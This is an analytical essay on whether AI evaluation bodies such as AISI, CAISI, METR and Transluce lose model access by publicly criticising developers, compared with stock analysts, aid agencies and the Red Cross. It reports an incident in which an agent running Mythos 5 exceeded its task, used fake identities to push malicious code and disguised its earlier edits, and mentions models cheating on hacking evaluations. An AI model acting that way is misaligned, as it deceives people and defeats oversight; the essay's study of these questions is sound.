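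If AISI routinely published the date it received each model next to the model's release date, readers could see when access came late, and the institute would not have to accuse anyone. The date a government received a model is hardly a trade secret, and a company would find it harder to resent a line in a standard table than a public complaint. AISI would need to start publishing the dates when it had no dispute under way, or the first table would look like an accusation.

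### Why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1

In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a set of US organisations and did not submit it to AISI. Jones (2026) notes in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. The Financial Times broke the story. The Cabinet Office neither confirmed nor disputed the report, saying that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access.

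Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from the institute raised an obvious suspicion of retaliation, because the institute had recently disclosed that an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos 5, had tried to deceive real people during a test. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) mentioned both events together in its headline, but also reported that Anthropic had neither explained the exclusion nor linked it to the findings.

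A better explanation emerged two weeks later: the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

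The official's account doesn't entirely fit Jones's report that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release, within days of missing out on Mythos 5.1. American officials may have finished with Astra first, or applied the policy less consistently than the official suggested. Anthropic had particular reason to be careful, because the government had effectively banned two of its models in June. These circumstances make a request from Washington a more likely cause than anger at AISI, though both could have influenced Anthropic.

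On October 12 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute would keep its pre-release access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). But the British government can't guarantee this, because the access depends on American companies and officials.

The episode also weakens the case for keeping quiet to protect access, because tact towards a developer doesn't protect the institute from a decision made in the White House. In the invented example from the rule for choosing, access to a developer's next ten releases was worth 0.15H, or 15% of the harm at stake in one bad release. If the White House withholds four of the ten whatever AISI says, access is worth only 0.09H. If speaking out adds 50 percentage points to the risk of losing access, this lower value reduces the confidence AISI needs before speaking out from 37.5% to 22.5%.

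### What AISI publishes when the results are alarming

AISI publishes many findings that are uncomfortable for developers. In February 2026 it described an automated way to defeat the safeguards of the best-defended systems. In July it reported finding models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. But it often publishes its results after a model's release, even when it tested the model beforehand. Its pre-deployment evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out four weeks after Anthropic released the model.

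On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The finding was about capability, and AISI said it supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the models' hacking ability.

The test could not show whether the models were safe to sell, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that customers would face. GPT-6 Astra had already been on sale for almost three months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. This was sensible advice for the possible victims of an attack, but it included no request to OpenAI.

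AISI's disclosure about Mythos 5 concerned the model's conduct. According to its *Incident Report*, staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. They had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the filters that normally block such work. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

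In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to pressure a volunteer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The volunteer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so they are not independent signs of danger.

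AISI acknowledged that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to treat exceeding its task as the only way to succeed. AISI planned to have METR review the incident independently. The report includes no judgement on whether Anthropic should have restricted or withdrawn Mythos 5. AISI would have been in a weak position to demand either, because its own choices had helped cause the incident and it did not yet know how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

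On September 28, 25 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI reported that in simulations the model made this kind of attack more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about why newer Claude models did better. The improvement could have come from better training, which would be reassuring, or from the models' awareness that they were being tested, which would not be. AISI was therefore willing to disagree publicly with Anthropic on a point that affects how safe Anthropic's models appear.

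### Why CAISI's silence is harder to interpret

CAISI has stopped publishing its research, even though new agreements have given it access to models from five developers. In August, members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on how safely AI systems performed, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

CAISI has been more outspoken about foreign developers. In 2025 it published an evaluation that found security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and in the summer of 2026 it and AISI jointly found that China's Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in hacking ability. CAISI had no agreement with either developer to protect, and its findings suited American policy, so these reports are poor evidence that it would publicly criticise an American model.

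### Has either institute opposed a release?

Neither institute appears to have ever publicly opposed a model's release. AISI's list of posts from February 2024 to October 2026 includes test results, methods, partnerships and the Mythos 5 incident, but no call to delay or stop a release. Either institute may have objected in private.

The official act closest to a public objection was the American intervention of June 2026. Jones reports that the Commerce Department had raised concerns that users could bypass the models' safeguards. CAISI, which is part of that department, may have supplied some of the evidence, but it did not publicly argue against release. Anthropic's customers lost access to the models without seeing an evaluation that justified the decision.

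This record could have an explanation other than fear of losing access. If a government body announces that a company should not sell a product, many people will take that as an official decision, and companies could fairly ask what law allows it. METR can give an opinion without raising that question. AISI could still go further, for example by stating that its evidence does not support a developer's claim about safeguards. That would leave the decision on release with the developer and ministers.

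### What a government can offer its own evaluator

AISI can draw on expertise that few nonprofits could match. It built its recent network tests in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, which belongs to Britain's signals intelligence agency. It also has steady public funding and can brief ministers directly. A developer can't bankrupt it, and suing it would mean suing a government the developer may want as a customer.

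CAISI has fewer of these advantages. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. METR recently raised commitments of about seven times CAISI's allocation, although donors may spread the money over several years. In April 2026 CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired. The successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one developer does not seem to see a stronger CAISI as a threat.

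Private warnings work better when the government listens to its institute, so the institute has less reason to go public. In the earlier example, public warnings averted the harm 30% of the time and private ones 10%. Suppose that AISI's private warnings work 25% of the time because ministers can put pressure on the developer. Going public then gains only 0.05H. With A at 0.15H and q at 0.5, the threshold is 150%, and because this is above 100%, the institute never speaks publicly.

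Never speaking publicly undermines the case for silence for the nonprofit in that example, but not for the institute. Even if the institute only warns in private, its access is worth 10 × 0.05 × 0.25 × H, or 0.125H, and the threshold is still 125%.

The result depends on ministers acting on the institute's private warnings. If they usually ignore them, so that the warnings work only 10% of the time, the threshold returns to 37.5%. Outsiders can't tell whether ministers act, because they see neither the warnings nor the replies. A parliamentary committee could find out by asking AISI, in a closed session, how many serious concerns it had raised with ministers and what happened next.

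### How new names changed what the institutes do

The ministers who receive AISI's warnings also want to do business with the companies it tests. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. On the same day, the government announced a memorandum with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A minister promoting that partnership would not have welcomed a report that Anthropic's latest model was unfit for release.

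Kyle said that the renamed institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It has since published work on fraud and on AI-generated images of child abuse. It has also kept most of its work on the most extreme risks, including studies of whether models sabotage safety research or escape human control. By February 2026 it had assembled £27 million for outside research on alignment.

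The United States went further in June 2025, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still test for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it would also assess foreign systems and help protect American technology from burdensome regulation abroad. That last task could conflict with testing, because if CAISI found a serious fault in an American model, a foreign regulator could use the finding to justify the kind of rule CAISI is supposed to resist.

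The international network of such institutes has dropped "Safety" from its name. By November 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with Trump's preferred term for AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

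A centre with the president's attention might get a dangerous model delayed within days, as the Commerce Department did in June. But its staff would have to worry about offending the White House as well as the developers. A developer with allies in the White House could get a finding suppressed without threatening to withdraw a model.

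## Stock analysts and aid agencies that risked losing access by speaking out

Too few AI evaluators have fallen out with developers for anyone to know how often criticism leads to lost access. Stock analysts have faced a similar problem for decades, and researchers have studied it using tens of thousands of recommendations and company calls. There are far fewer cases involving aid agencies, but in some of them a government expelled its critics.

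### Why analysts need the managers they judge

A sell-side analyst works for a brokerage firm, forecasting companies' earnings and rating their shares, usually on a five-step scale from strong sell to strong buy. The firm's most important clients are hedge funds and mutual funds. An analyst can work from a listed company's public accounts alone, but managers can explain what the accounts leave unclear. In *Private Interaction Between Firm Management and Sell-Side Analysts*, Soltes (2012) estimates that managers across public companies spend thousands of hours a year with analysts.

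Brown, Call and colleagues (2013) surveyed about 365 analysts and interviewed others at length. Of those they asked about stock recommendations, 72% rated private phone calls with managers as very useful, a higher share than for any other kind of direct contact. More than half of the analysts had direct contact with management at least five times a year.

Access to executives also brings in money for brokers. Funds reward brokers who can get a chief executive to speak at a conference or spend a few days meeting investors. One analyst told the researchers that a company had cancelled a tour to meet investors immediately after he lowered his recommendation. Another said that when a company cuts an analyst off, the analyst's firm loses revenue as well as information.

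### What managers withhold from critics

Chen and Matsumoto's *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations* (2006) tested whether managers tell friendly analysts more by looking at the analysts' forecasts, since researchers can't listen to private phone calls. If managers do favour these analysts, their earnings forecasts should become more accurate relative to other analysts' after they publish a favourable recommendation. The study found this pattern across roughly 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002, with analysts who downgraded a share gaining significantly less accuracy than those who upgraded one. In the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006), Matsumoto lists ways managers can withhold information, such as ignoring phone calls, cancelling meetings and refusing to answer questions. The forecast evidence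 is indirect, since an analyst who has just recommended a share might also work harder on the next forecast.

Executives discuss quarterly results and take questions on earnings calls, which leave a public record. In *Evidence of management discrimination among analysts during earnings conference calls*, Mayew (2008) used transcripts of US calls from 2002 to 2005 and found that analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to ask a question. Analysts who downgraded the company took part less afterwards, but only if they lacked prestige.

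In *Playing Favorites*, Cohen, Lou and Malloy (2013) measured the preference in a much larger sample. The revised sample covers 91,878 calls in five countries. On many calls, executives can see on a screen who has joined and who wants to speak, and they tell the operator over a private line whom to introduce. On an average US call, fewer than four of the roughly ten analysts who cover the company get to ask anything. Each step up in an analyst's rating of the company raised that analyst's chance of asking a question by about six percentage points, from an average of 38%. The preference remained when the researchers compared analysts of the same company in the same quarter, and when they compared the companies that a single analyst covered.

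If the effect is the same at every step, an analyst who moves from "buy" to "sell" becomes about 12 percentage points less likely to get to ask a question on a call. With four calls a year, that is about one fewer question every two years. The loss matters because analysts who get to ask questions forecast more accurately afterwards, but most analysts could tolerate it.

Cohen and colleagues could not see who had asked to speak, so some critics may simply have stayed quiet. To check, they looked separately at the 25% to 30% of calls that ended with an announcement that nobody was waiting to ask a question, since the company had not excluded anyone on those calls. Favouring friendly analysts predicted a fall in the share price around the next results only on the other calls, which suggests that companies were deliberately keeping critics out.

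The penalty varied widely between companies and quarters. An estimated 17% to 22% of companies strongly favoured friendly analysts in any given quarter, and the most common run lasted one quarter. Companies showed more favouritism when they had only just met earnings forecasts, and before they issued new shares or their executives sold shares. In April 2007 the packaging company Sealed Air took questions only from analysts who rated it particularly highly. Three months later it missed expectations and its shares fell 7%. A critic might therefore keep access to a company for years, then lose it in the quarter when a hard question would be most useful.

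### What analysts expect to happen

Brown and colleagues also asked half of the analysts what would probably happen if they published an earnings forecast well below the consensus, the average view of other analysts. They asked the other half the same question about a stock recommendation. The table shows the percentage who rated each consequence very likely.

| Consequence | After a low forecast | After a low recommendation |
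|---|---|---|
| Clients find the analyst more credible | 21.4% | 26.6% |
| Loss of access to management | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| No questions on future earnings calls | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| Harm to the employer's business with the company | 7.6% | 12.8% |
| Lower pay | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Promotion less likely | 1.6% | 0.6% |

The table shows what analysts believed, not that a quarter of negative recommendations end in exclusion. Their beliefs also varied widely, and 18% thought a loss of access was very unlikely even after a low recommendation. But people are deterred by what they believe will happen, and in the interviews analysts said the threat of exclusion significantly affected how they did their jobs. Several thought it most affected inexperienced colleagues, who were less able to do independent research.

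Analysts thought a low recommendation was riskier than a low forecast, although the difference was only weakly statistically significant. A forecast can be checked against later results, while a recommendation tells investors what to do with the shares, and managers apparently resent the recommendation more.

The pressure seems to come more from the companies under review than from the analysts' own bosses. In a survey by Brown and colleagues, 76% of analysts said managers at their brokerage never pushed for more favourable recommendations than the research supported.

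Companies can also discourage criticism by doing favours for analysts. *Business professors show that one good turn elicits better stock ratings* (University of Texas at Austin, 2007) describes surveys of analysts from 2000 to 2003, in which 63% reported favours from executives. The most common was an introduction to a top manager at another company, followed by career advice. Analysts who had received at least two favours were half as likely to downgrade a company after poor results as those who had received none. The researchers controlled for how much the analysts and executives socialised, so friendship alone does not explain the difference. The academic version, *Sociopolitical Dynamics in Relations Between Top Managers and Security Analysts* (Westphal and Clement, 2008), also reports that retaliation against one analyst may deter others from giving negative ratings. A company may therefore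 need to punish critics only occasionally, in which case the number of analysts punished would understate how much criticism the threat prevents.

### Regulation FD, before and after

In October 2000 the United States tried to use the law to make analysts' access to companies depend less on favourable coverage. Regulation Fair Disclosure, or Regulation FD, requires a listed company that deliberately gives important information to an analyst to publish it at the same time. A company that discloses such information by accident has 24 hours to publish it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC, explained that without the rule analysts might feel pressure to "report favorably about a company or otherwise slant their analysis" to keep their access.

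The proposal drew more than 6,000 comment letters. *Did Regulation FD Prevent Selective Disclosure?* (Campbell, Twedt and Whipple, 2016) reports that individual investors generally supported the proposal, while analysts and large investors feared that companies would respond by disclosing less to everyone.

Early studies suggested that the rule was working. Chen and Matsumoto found that favourable analysts gained extra accuracy before the rule but not after it, and Cohen and colleagues cite five other studies which concluded that the rule had curbed selective disclosure. However, Chen and Matsumoto's data cover only about 20 months under the rule, compared with seven years before it, so a smaller effect could have persisted undetected. Those 20 months also included a stock market crash and the Enron accounting scandal, which gave managers and analysts other reasons to be careful.

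Later research found that favouritism survived where Regulation FD did not reach. All the calls Mayew studied took place after the rule came in, as did the US calls that Cohen and colleagues studied. On an earnings call everyone hears the answer at once, which satisfies the rule, but the company still chooses who asks. *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (Green, Jame and colleagues, 2014) looked at investor conferences run by brokers. When a company had attended a broker's conference, recommendation changes by that broker's analysts moved the share price more, and the broker's earnings forecasts were more accurate. The effect on prices was strongest in the days after the conference.

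Companies may also have broken the rule. Campbell and colleagues examined trading around announcements that companies made to comply with it. They found that 20% of the unusual trading in the two hours around an announcement took place in the hour before it, when only insiders should have known the news. The SEC brought only ten enforcement actions in the rule's first seven years.

The critics who feared less disclosure were partly right. Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson (2013), in *Regulation FD*, reviewed the research and found that the average company's investors were no worse informed, and that some companies published more. But the market received less information about small and high-technology companies. In private meetings, companies still gave out details too minor to fall under the rule, which a skilled analyst could combine into something valuable.

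Analysts told Brown and colleagues that the rule had been a "game changer", though managers had since become easier to reach. One thought the profession was "almost back to where we were pre-Reg FD, but not quite". The law seems to have made managers much more careful with important unpublished information, the only thing it covered. It did little to limit their choice of whose calls to return, and it never required a company to talk to a critic.

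### Médecins Sans Frontières in Ethiopia

Aid agencies can lose far more than stock analysts by speaking out. Their staff often witness abuses by the government that lets them work, and if they denounce it they may have to leave their patients. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, was founded partly because of a disagreement over this choice. Some of the French doctors who founded it in 1971 had worked for the Red Cross during Nigeria's civil war and had objected to its silence about what they saw.

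MSF faced the choice itself in Ethiopia during the 1984–85 famine. The military government was moving hundreds of thousands of people from the north to the south, many by force and in terrible conditions. Officials attracted people with food aid, then put them on lorries and planes. MSF's French section, which ran medical and feeding centres in the north, estimated that the programme had killed up to 100,000 people. Alex de Waal, a historian of the famine, later put the number at 50,000 or more. MSF publicly denounced the programme in the autumn of 1985, and Ethiopia expelled it in early December.

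MSF gave up its patients for a chance to stop the deportations, but its access to them was doing less good than a count of patients would imply, because the aid was also helping the government gather people for removal. An agency can do harm by staying if its feeding centre saves some children but helps the army seize other families. Other agencies, most of which said little in public, remained in Ethiopia and could care for some of the people MSF left behind.

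The government suspended the resettlement early in 1986 and later resumed it on a smaller scale. MSF's protest and the publicity around its expulsion probably contributed by making the programme harder for Western donors to ignore. But the donors also had their own concerns, the programme was expensive, and the worst of the famine was passing, so nobody can say how many lives the protest saved.

### Sudan's expulsion of 13 agencies

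On March 4, 2009, the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for the arrest of Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, over atrocities in Darfur. Sudan began expelling foreign aid agencies the same day. It expelled 13 in all, including Oxfam, CARE, Save the Children and two sections of MSF, and closed three Sudanese organisations. It accused them of passing information to the court, which they denied. The United Nations warned that more than a million people could lose food aid, health care or clean water.

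Silence did little to protect the agencies in this case. Some of the 13 had criticised the government and others had been careful not to, but a court's decision provoked the expulsions. An agency that had kept quiet for years to stay in Darfur was expelled anyway, and it lost the chance to say what it knew while its staff were still there to gather evidence.

The government had punished a critic less severely in an earlier dispute in Darfur. In March 2005 MSF's Dutch section published a report on rape, based on its treatment of almost 500 victims. The authorities arrested two of its senior staff that May, then dropped the charges within weeks. The section kept its access and went on working in Darfur until the expulsions nearly four years later.

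Sudan partly reversed the expulsions. Within months it allowed branches of several agencies, including CARE and Mercy Corps, to register under different names. The government needed the services the agencies had provided. But many aid workers thought those who remained had become more cautious about speaking out. Westphal and Clement describe the same effect on bystanders among analysts.

These examples don't show how often critics lose access. The Ethiopia and Sudan cases are famous because the agencies lost theirs, and nobody has counted the critical statements that governments ignored. An evaluator that estimated its own risk from these two cases would probably overestimate it.

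### When the Red Cross will denounce in public

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) visits prisoners of war and other detainees, which it can do only if their captors agree. It normally reports what it finds to those captors in confidence. But it has also published the conditions under which it may depart from that practice, first in its own journal in 1981 and in a fuller version in 2005. It reserves the right to condemn violations of the laws of war publicly if all four are met:

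- the violations are major, and repeated or likely to be repeated;
- its staff have witnessed them, or reliable and verifiable sources have established them;
- confidential approaches to the authorities have failed to stop them;
- publicity is in the interest of the people affected or threatened.

The ICRC can also take the milder step of saying publicly that its confidential talks with a government are not working, without disclosing what they are about. If a government publishes extracts from a confidential ICRC report, the ICRC reserves the right to publish the whole report, so that nobody can use the flattering passages alone.

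The ICRC applied its conditions for public condemnation in June 2007, when it condemned Myanmar's military government for abuses that included forcing thousands of prisoners to carry supplies for the army. It had little access left to lose, because it had been unable to visit the country's prisons properly since about the end of 2005, when the government would not accept its usual terms. Visits resumed in 2013, after political reforms had begun, so it is hard to tell whether the condemnation delayed or hastened them.

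The fourth condition leaves a lot of room for judgement, because an organisation reluctant to speak can nearly always argue that publicity would hurt the people it wants to help. The conditions also allow the ICRC to speak out but don't require it to. A government dealing with cautious ICRC leaders might reasonably bet that they will never criticise it publicly.

### How an advance rule changes what both sides expect

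Even a loose rule about when the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) will speak publicly helps a government decide whether to open its prisons. Admitting delegates is less risky because the government knows the ICRC will not call a press conference after one bad visit. The government also has a reason to take the private reports seriously, since ignoring them for long enough could end in public condemnation. The ICRC benefits too, because a public statement looks less like a sudden act of hostility if the government knew the terms when it agreed to the visits.

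An evaluator could get the same benefits. Suppose, using invented figures, that a public objection adds 50 percentage points to the risk of losing access, and that a developer which expects publication fixes six out of ten serious problems after a private warning. The evaluator then has to go public about only four in ten, so the average added risk per serious problem is 0.4 × 50, or 20 points. If the developer doesn't believe the threat and fixes only one in ten, the average is 45 points. The evaluator therefore has to keep its word the first time, because if it backs down, later warnings will achieve less and it will more often have to choose between staying silent and objecting in public.

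If the rule would make the evaluator publish almost any finding, developers may refuse it access, but they can ignore a rule that hardly any finding would trigger. A developer can also use a precise threshold to work out how much it can get away with, though a vague one gives the evaluator an excuse for doing nothing.

An evaluator would need to change the ICRC's conditions before using them. It could keep the standard of evidence by promising to go public only about results that its own staff had reproduced, or that rested on records they had seen. But the ICRC's condition that violations be "repeated" doesn't suit a model that might do serious damage the first time, so a single release with a confirmed, severe fault should be enough. The evaluator also can't spend months on confidential approaches when its testing lasts a week. It would need to set a deadline in days and publish after that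 unless the developer had fixed the fault or postponed the release. It could still withhold technical details that would help an attacker.

AI evaluators could adopt the milder options more easily. Apollo's complaint in December 2026 about the scope of its work at OpenAI resembled an ICRC statement that talks were failing, because it disclosed no finding about a model. If Apollo had already published a rule for when it would make such a complaint, OpenAI would have had less reason to be surprised. The right to publish a whole report after someone quotes it selectively would also suit evaluators, since developers like to cite favourable conclusions without the caveats.

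An evaluator can't credibly promise to object in public if its contract requires the developer's approval for every publication, so it has to get an exception written into the contract before it starts work.

### Which findings apply to AI evaluators

An evaluator risks far more than the analysts' penalty of one lost question every two years, for two reasons. First, an analyst whom managers ignore loses an advantage over nine or so rivals but still has the company's accounts, whereas an evaluator without pre-release access has nothing to test until the model is on sale. Second, analysts work for clients who pay for good judgement, which is why so many analysts expected a bold recommendation to improve their standing. The public benefits from an evaluator's candour but doesn't usually pay for it.

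The way companies treat critics seems more likely to carry over to AI developers. Managers rarely had to ban an analyst because they could ignore the analyst's calls or take someone else's question, and a developer can do the same to an evaluator. The timing probably carries over too. Listed companies avoided their critics most when they had something to hide or shares to sell, and a developer with a doubtful model or an upcoming share sale has the same motives. METR's critical reviews of Anthropic mostly concerned models already in use, so they may be weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave in the week before an important release.

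If Mayew's finding about prestige among analysts also applies to AI evaluators, METR, probably the best known of the nonprofits, can publish criticism that would make a new organisation lose access. METR's good treatment should therefore give other evaluators little reassurance. However, qualified evaluators are so scarce that developers may find even an obscure one harder to replace than a junior analyst.

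The difference between forecasts and recommendations probably also applies to AI evaluation. Developers are likely to accept a test score more readily than a judgement that they should delay a release. Evaluators that want to keep their access therefore have a reason to publish numbers and leave the conclusion to readers, even when the evaluators are better placed to draw it.

Regulation FD is harder to copy. To the extent that it worked, it did so because a company can publish an earnings figure to everyone at once. A developer can't safely give everyone an unreleased model. The closest equivalent would be a requirement to give every approved evaluator the same access on the same day, regardless of what the evaluator had written before. Judging by the analysts' experience, favouritism would then move to whatever the requirement left out, such as how quickly engineers answer questions.

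Aid agencies are closer to evaluators than stock analysts are in one respect, since a government can end their work completely. But unlike a military government fighting a civil war, developers can't arrest anyone, and they want outsiders' approval to sell their products. An agency also knows fairly well what it would lose by speaking out, because it is already treating patients. An evaluator that stays quiet is protecting warnings it might give about models nobody has built yet, and it can easily exaggerate their value.

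Evaluators have fewer places to work than the large aid agencies. MSF had programmes in many other countries when Ethiopia expelled it, whereas Apollo relies on OpenAI for most of its assessments. The patients MSF left behind also had other agencies nearby, but if a developer expels the only evaluator it has admitted, no outsider is left to examine its next model before release.

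## Shared minimum terms among evaluators

Developers would find it harder to expel critics one at a time if evaluators agreed on the terms they would accept and on how to respond when a developer dropped an evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI systems, has started work on the terms.

### The AI Evaluator Forum and its standard

Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists seven other founders: METR, SecureBio, the think tank RAND, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard project. Apollo Research was not a founder. The Forum had twelve members by November 2026.

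In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations that covers evaluators' independence, their access and their openness about both. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has endorsed the standard's key provisions. Under AEF-1, the developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. The checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the developer or a direct competitor.

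Bak-Coleman thinks these clauses are too permissive. The employment question does not cover people who have just left a developer or are about to join one. One member of METR's team for the November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still truthfully answer "No". METR disclosed the talks anyway, and Bak-Coleman links to its disclosures. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake in them but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. This could matter for Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and took investment from Anthropic in 2025.

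The Forum could close these gaps in a second version. Bak-Coleman's objection that AEF-1 cannot address the leverage developers get from controlling future access is harder to resolve, because an evaluator can answer every checklist question honestly and still soften its report to get invited back.

### Reporting a gap or refusing the work

In its open letter of September 2026, AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection from retaliation, full editorial control, and access equivalent to that of a company's "highly privileged employees". Under these terms, developers could redact only for a limited time and only to protect certain interests, such as security, privacy and critical intellectual property. Evaluators could also speak directly to the company's board.

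Two months later Transluce, whose chief executive had signed the letter in a personal capacity, accepted much weaker terms for its pilot at OpenAI. It has neither employee-like access nor the right to publish results about internal-only models, and it plans to document these limits using AEF-1. METR, another founder, published its October review of Anthropic's risk report under terms that let Anthropic veto it, and disclosed this to readers. In practice, leading members accept work on terms that don't meet the Forum's own demands, and they report where those terms fall short.

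If members had to refuse such work, the public would lose whatever Transluce learns at OpenAI, and its place might go to a firm that discloses nothing about its terms. But a developer that can get respected evaluators on poor terms has little reason to offer better ones. Members could agree on a short list of terms they would always refuse, starting with any ban on describing the contract. The sample terms OpenAI published in 2025 made the agreement itself confidential, so an evaluator bound by them would need permission to fill in the AEF-1 checklist truthfully.

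The Forum's letter cites three founders, Transluce, METR and SecureBio, as early adopters of AEF-1. Apollo Research published its own principles twelve days after the letter and invited developers and evaluators to adopt them. OpenAI had issued its own a week before Apollo. On the day the letter came out, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) stated that there were not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. AEF-1 was nine months old by then, but it covers outside evaluations in general. As long as several sets of rules compete, a developer can choose the least demanding and still say that it follows a standard.

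### When a developer looks for a replacement

A developer that cuts off an evaluator who criticizes it usually still wants an outside review to show governments and customers, so its threat to end access depends on another credible evaluator taking the critic's place.

Suppose that five evaluators are able to do the work, and one of them publicly criticises a release. The developer will drop the critic if at least one of the other four agrees to step in, and will otherwise keep it. Each of the four has an independent 70% chance of declining. The chance that somebody accepts is

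1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

In the invented example from the rule for choosing, future access is worth 0.15H and speaking publicly gains 0.20H. The evaluator should therefore speak once its confidence passes 0.75 × q, where q is the added risk of losing access. If q is 76%, the threshold is 57%.

Now suppose the public trusts only three of the five, including the critic. Hiring either of the two it doesn't trust wouldn't reassure the public, so the developer has two possible replacements. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, and the threshold falls to 38%.

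| How the other evaluators behave | Risk of being replaced | Confidence needed to speak |
|---|---|---|
| All are certain to decline | 0% | 0% |
| Each has a 70% chance of declining, and the public trusts all five | 76% | 57% |
| Each has a 70% chance of declining, and the public trusts three | 51% | 38% |
| One that the public trusts is certain to accept | 100% | 75% |

The zero in the first row excludes the harm from false alarms. If a false alarm does 0.05H of harm, as in the earlier example, the critic needs 20% confidence even when its colleagues fully support it.

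If one evaluator breaks the pact and the public trusts it, the developer regains its power, even if the other three stay loyal. A pact among a few well-known organisations could therefore work better than one among dozens. AEF-1 might help even though its members don't treat it as binding. If a replacement evaluator had to publish the terms it accepted, readers could see that it had agreed to conditions its predecessor rejected, and might trust it less.

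The pact could also backfire. An angry developer might drop the critic anyway, leaving its next model without outside review. A capable and outspoken replacement would have preserved most of the benefit of the critic's access, so declining to replace a colleague makes most sense when the likely replacements are timid. The Forum's letter also asks each developer to host several evaluators, which improves the work but makes any one of them easier for the developer to drop.

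### Joint statements and lists of refusals

Evaluators can act together at much lower risk by signing a joint statement. The Forum's letter had more than 100 signatories at first and later more than 200, far too many for developers to punish. But the letter did not accuse any company, and its signatories spoke only for themselves.

The four organisations assessing OpenAI could together issue a more pointed statement on whether their access was enough to answer the questions they had agreed to answer. OpenAI could hardly remove all four without abandoning its evaluation programme. The organisations would have to compare their access terms to write the statement, so each contract would need to let the evaluator show its terms to the other three.

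Evaluators could also publish every refusal of access. Transluce has promised to do this for its pilot. If all evaluators used the same format, readers could see whether a developer had refused to share a model's raw reasoning with one organisation or with everybody, and whether an evaluator's access had shrunk after a critical report. An evaluator could keep its record free of refusals by asking for very little, or make a developer look secretive by asking for things it didn't need. A standard list of requests would prevent both. It might include a version of the model without safeguards, the model's full reasoning and a minimum testing period.

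### Marking developers down for withheld evidence

Evaluators could go further and give a developer a worse score when it withholds evidence. Buck, who works at Redwood Research, describes the dilemma in a post on the forum LessWrong. If assessors make their best guess about the missing evidence, a developer that is doing surprisingly badly gains by hiding that fact. If they assume the worst, their scores no longer mean what readers think they mean, and the developer can say that the assessor has no idea what is going on.

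That reply is especially persuasive to people who know more than the assessor. AI Lab Watch, a site that rated developers' safety practices, initially gave Google a poor score for security because Google had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible or less useful to them. An evaluator could lose influence with a developer's own staff this way.

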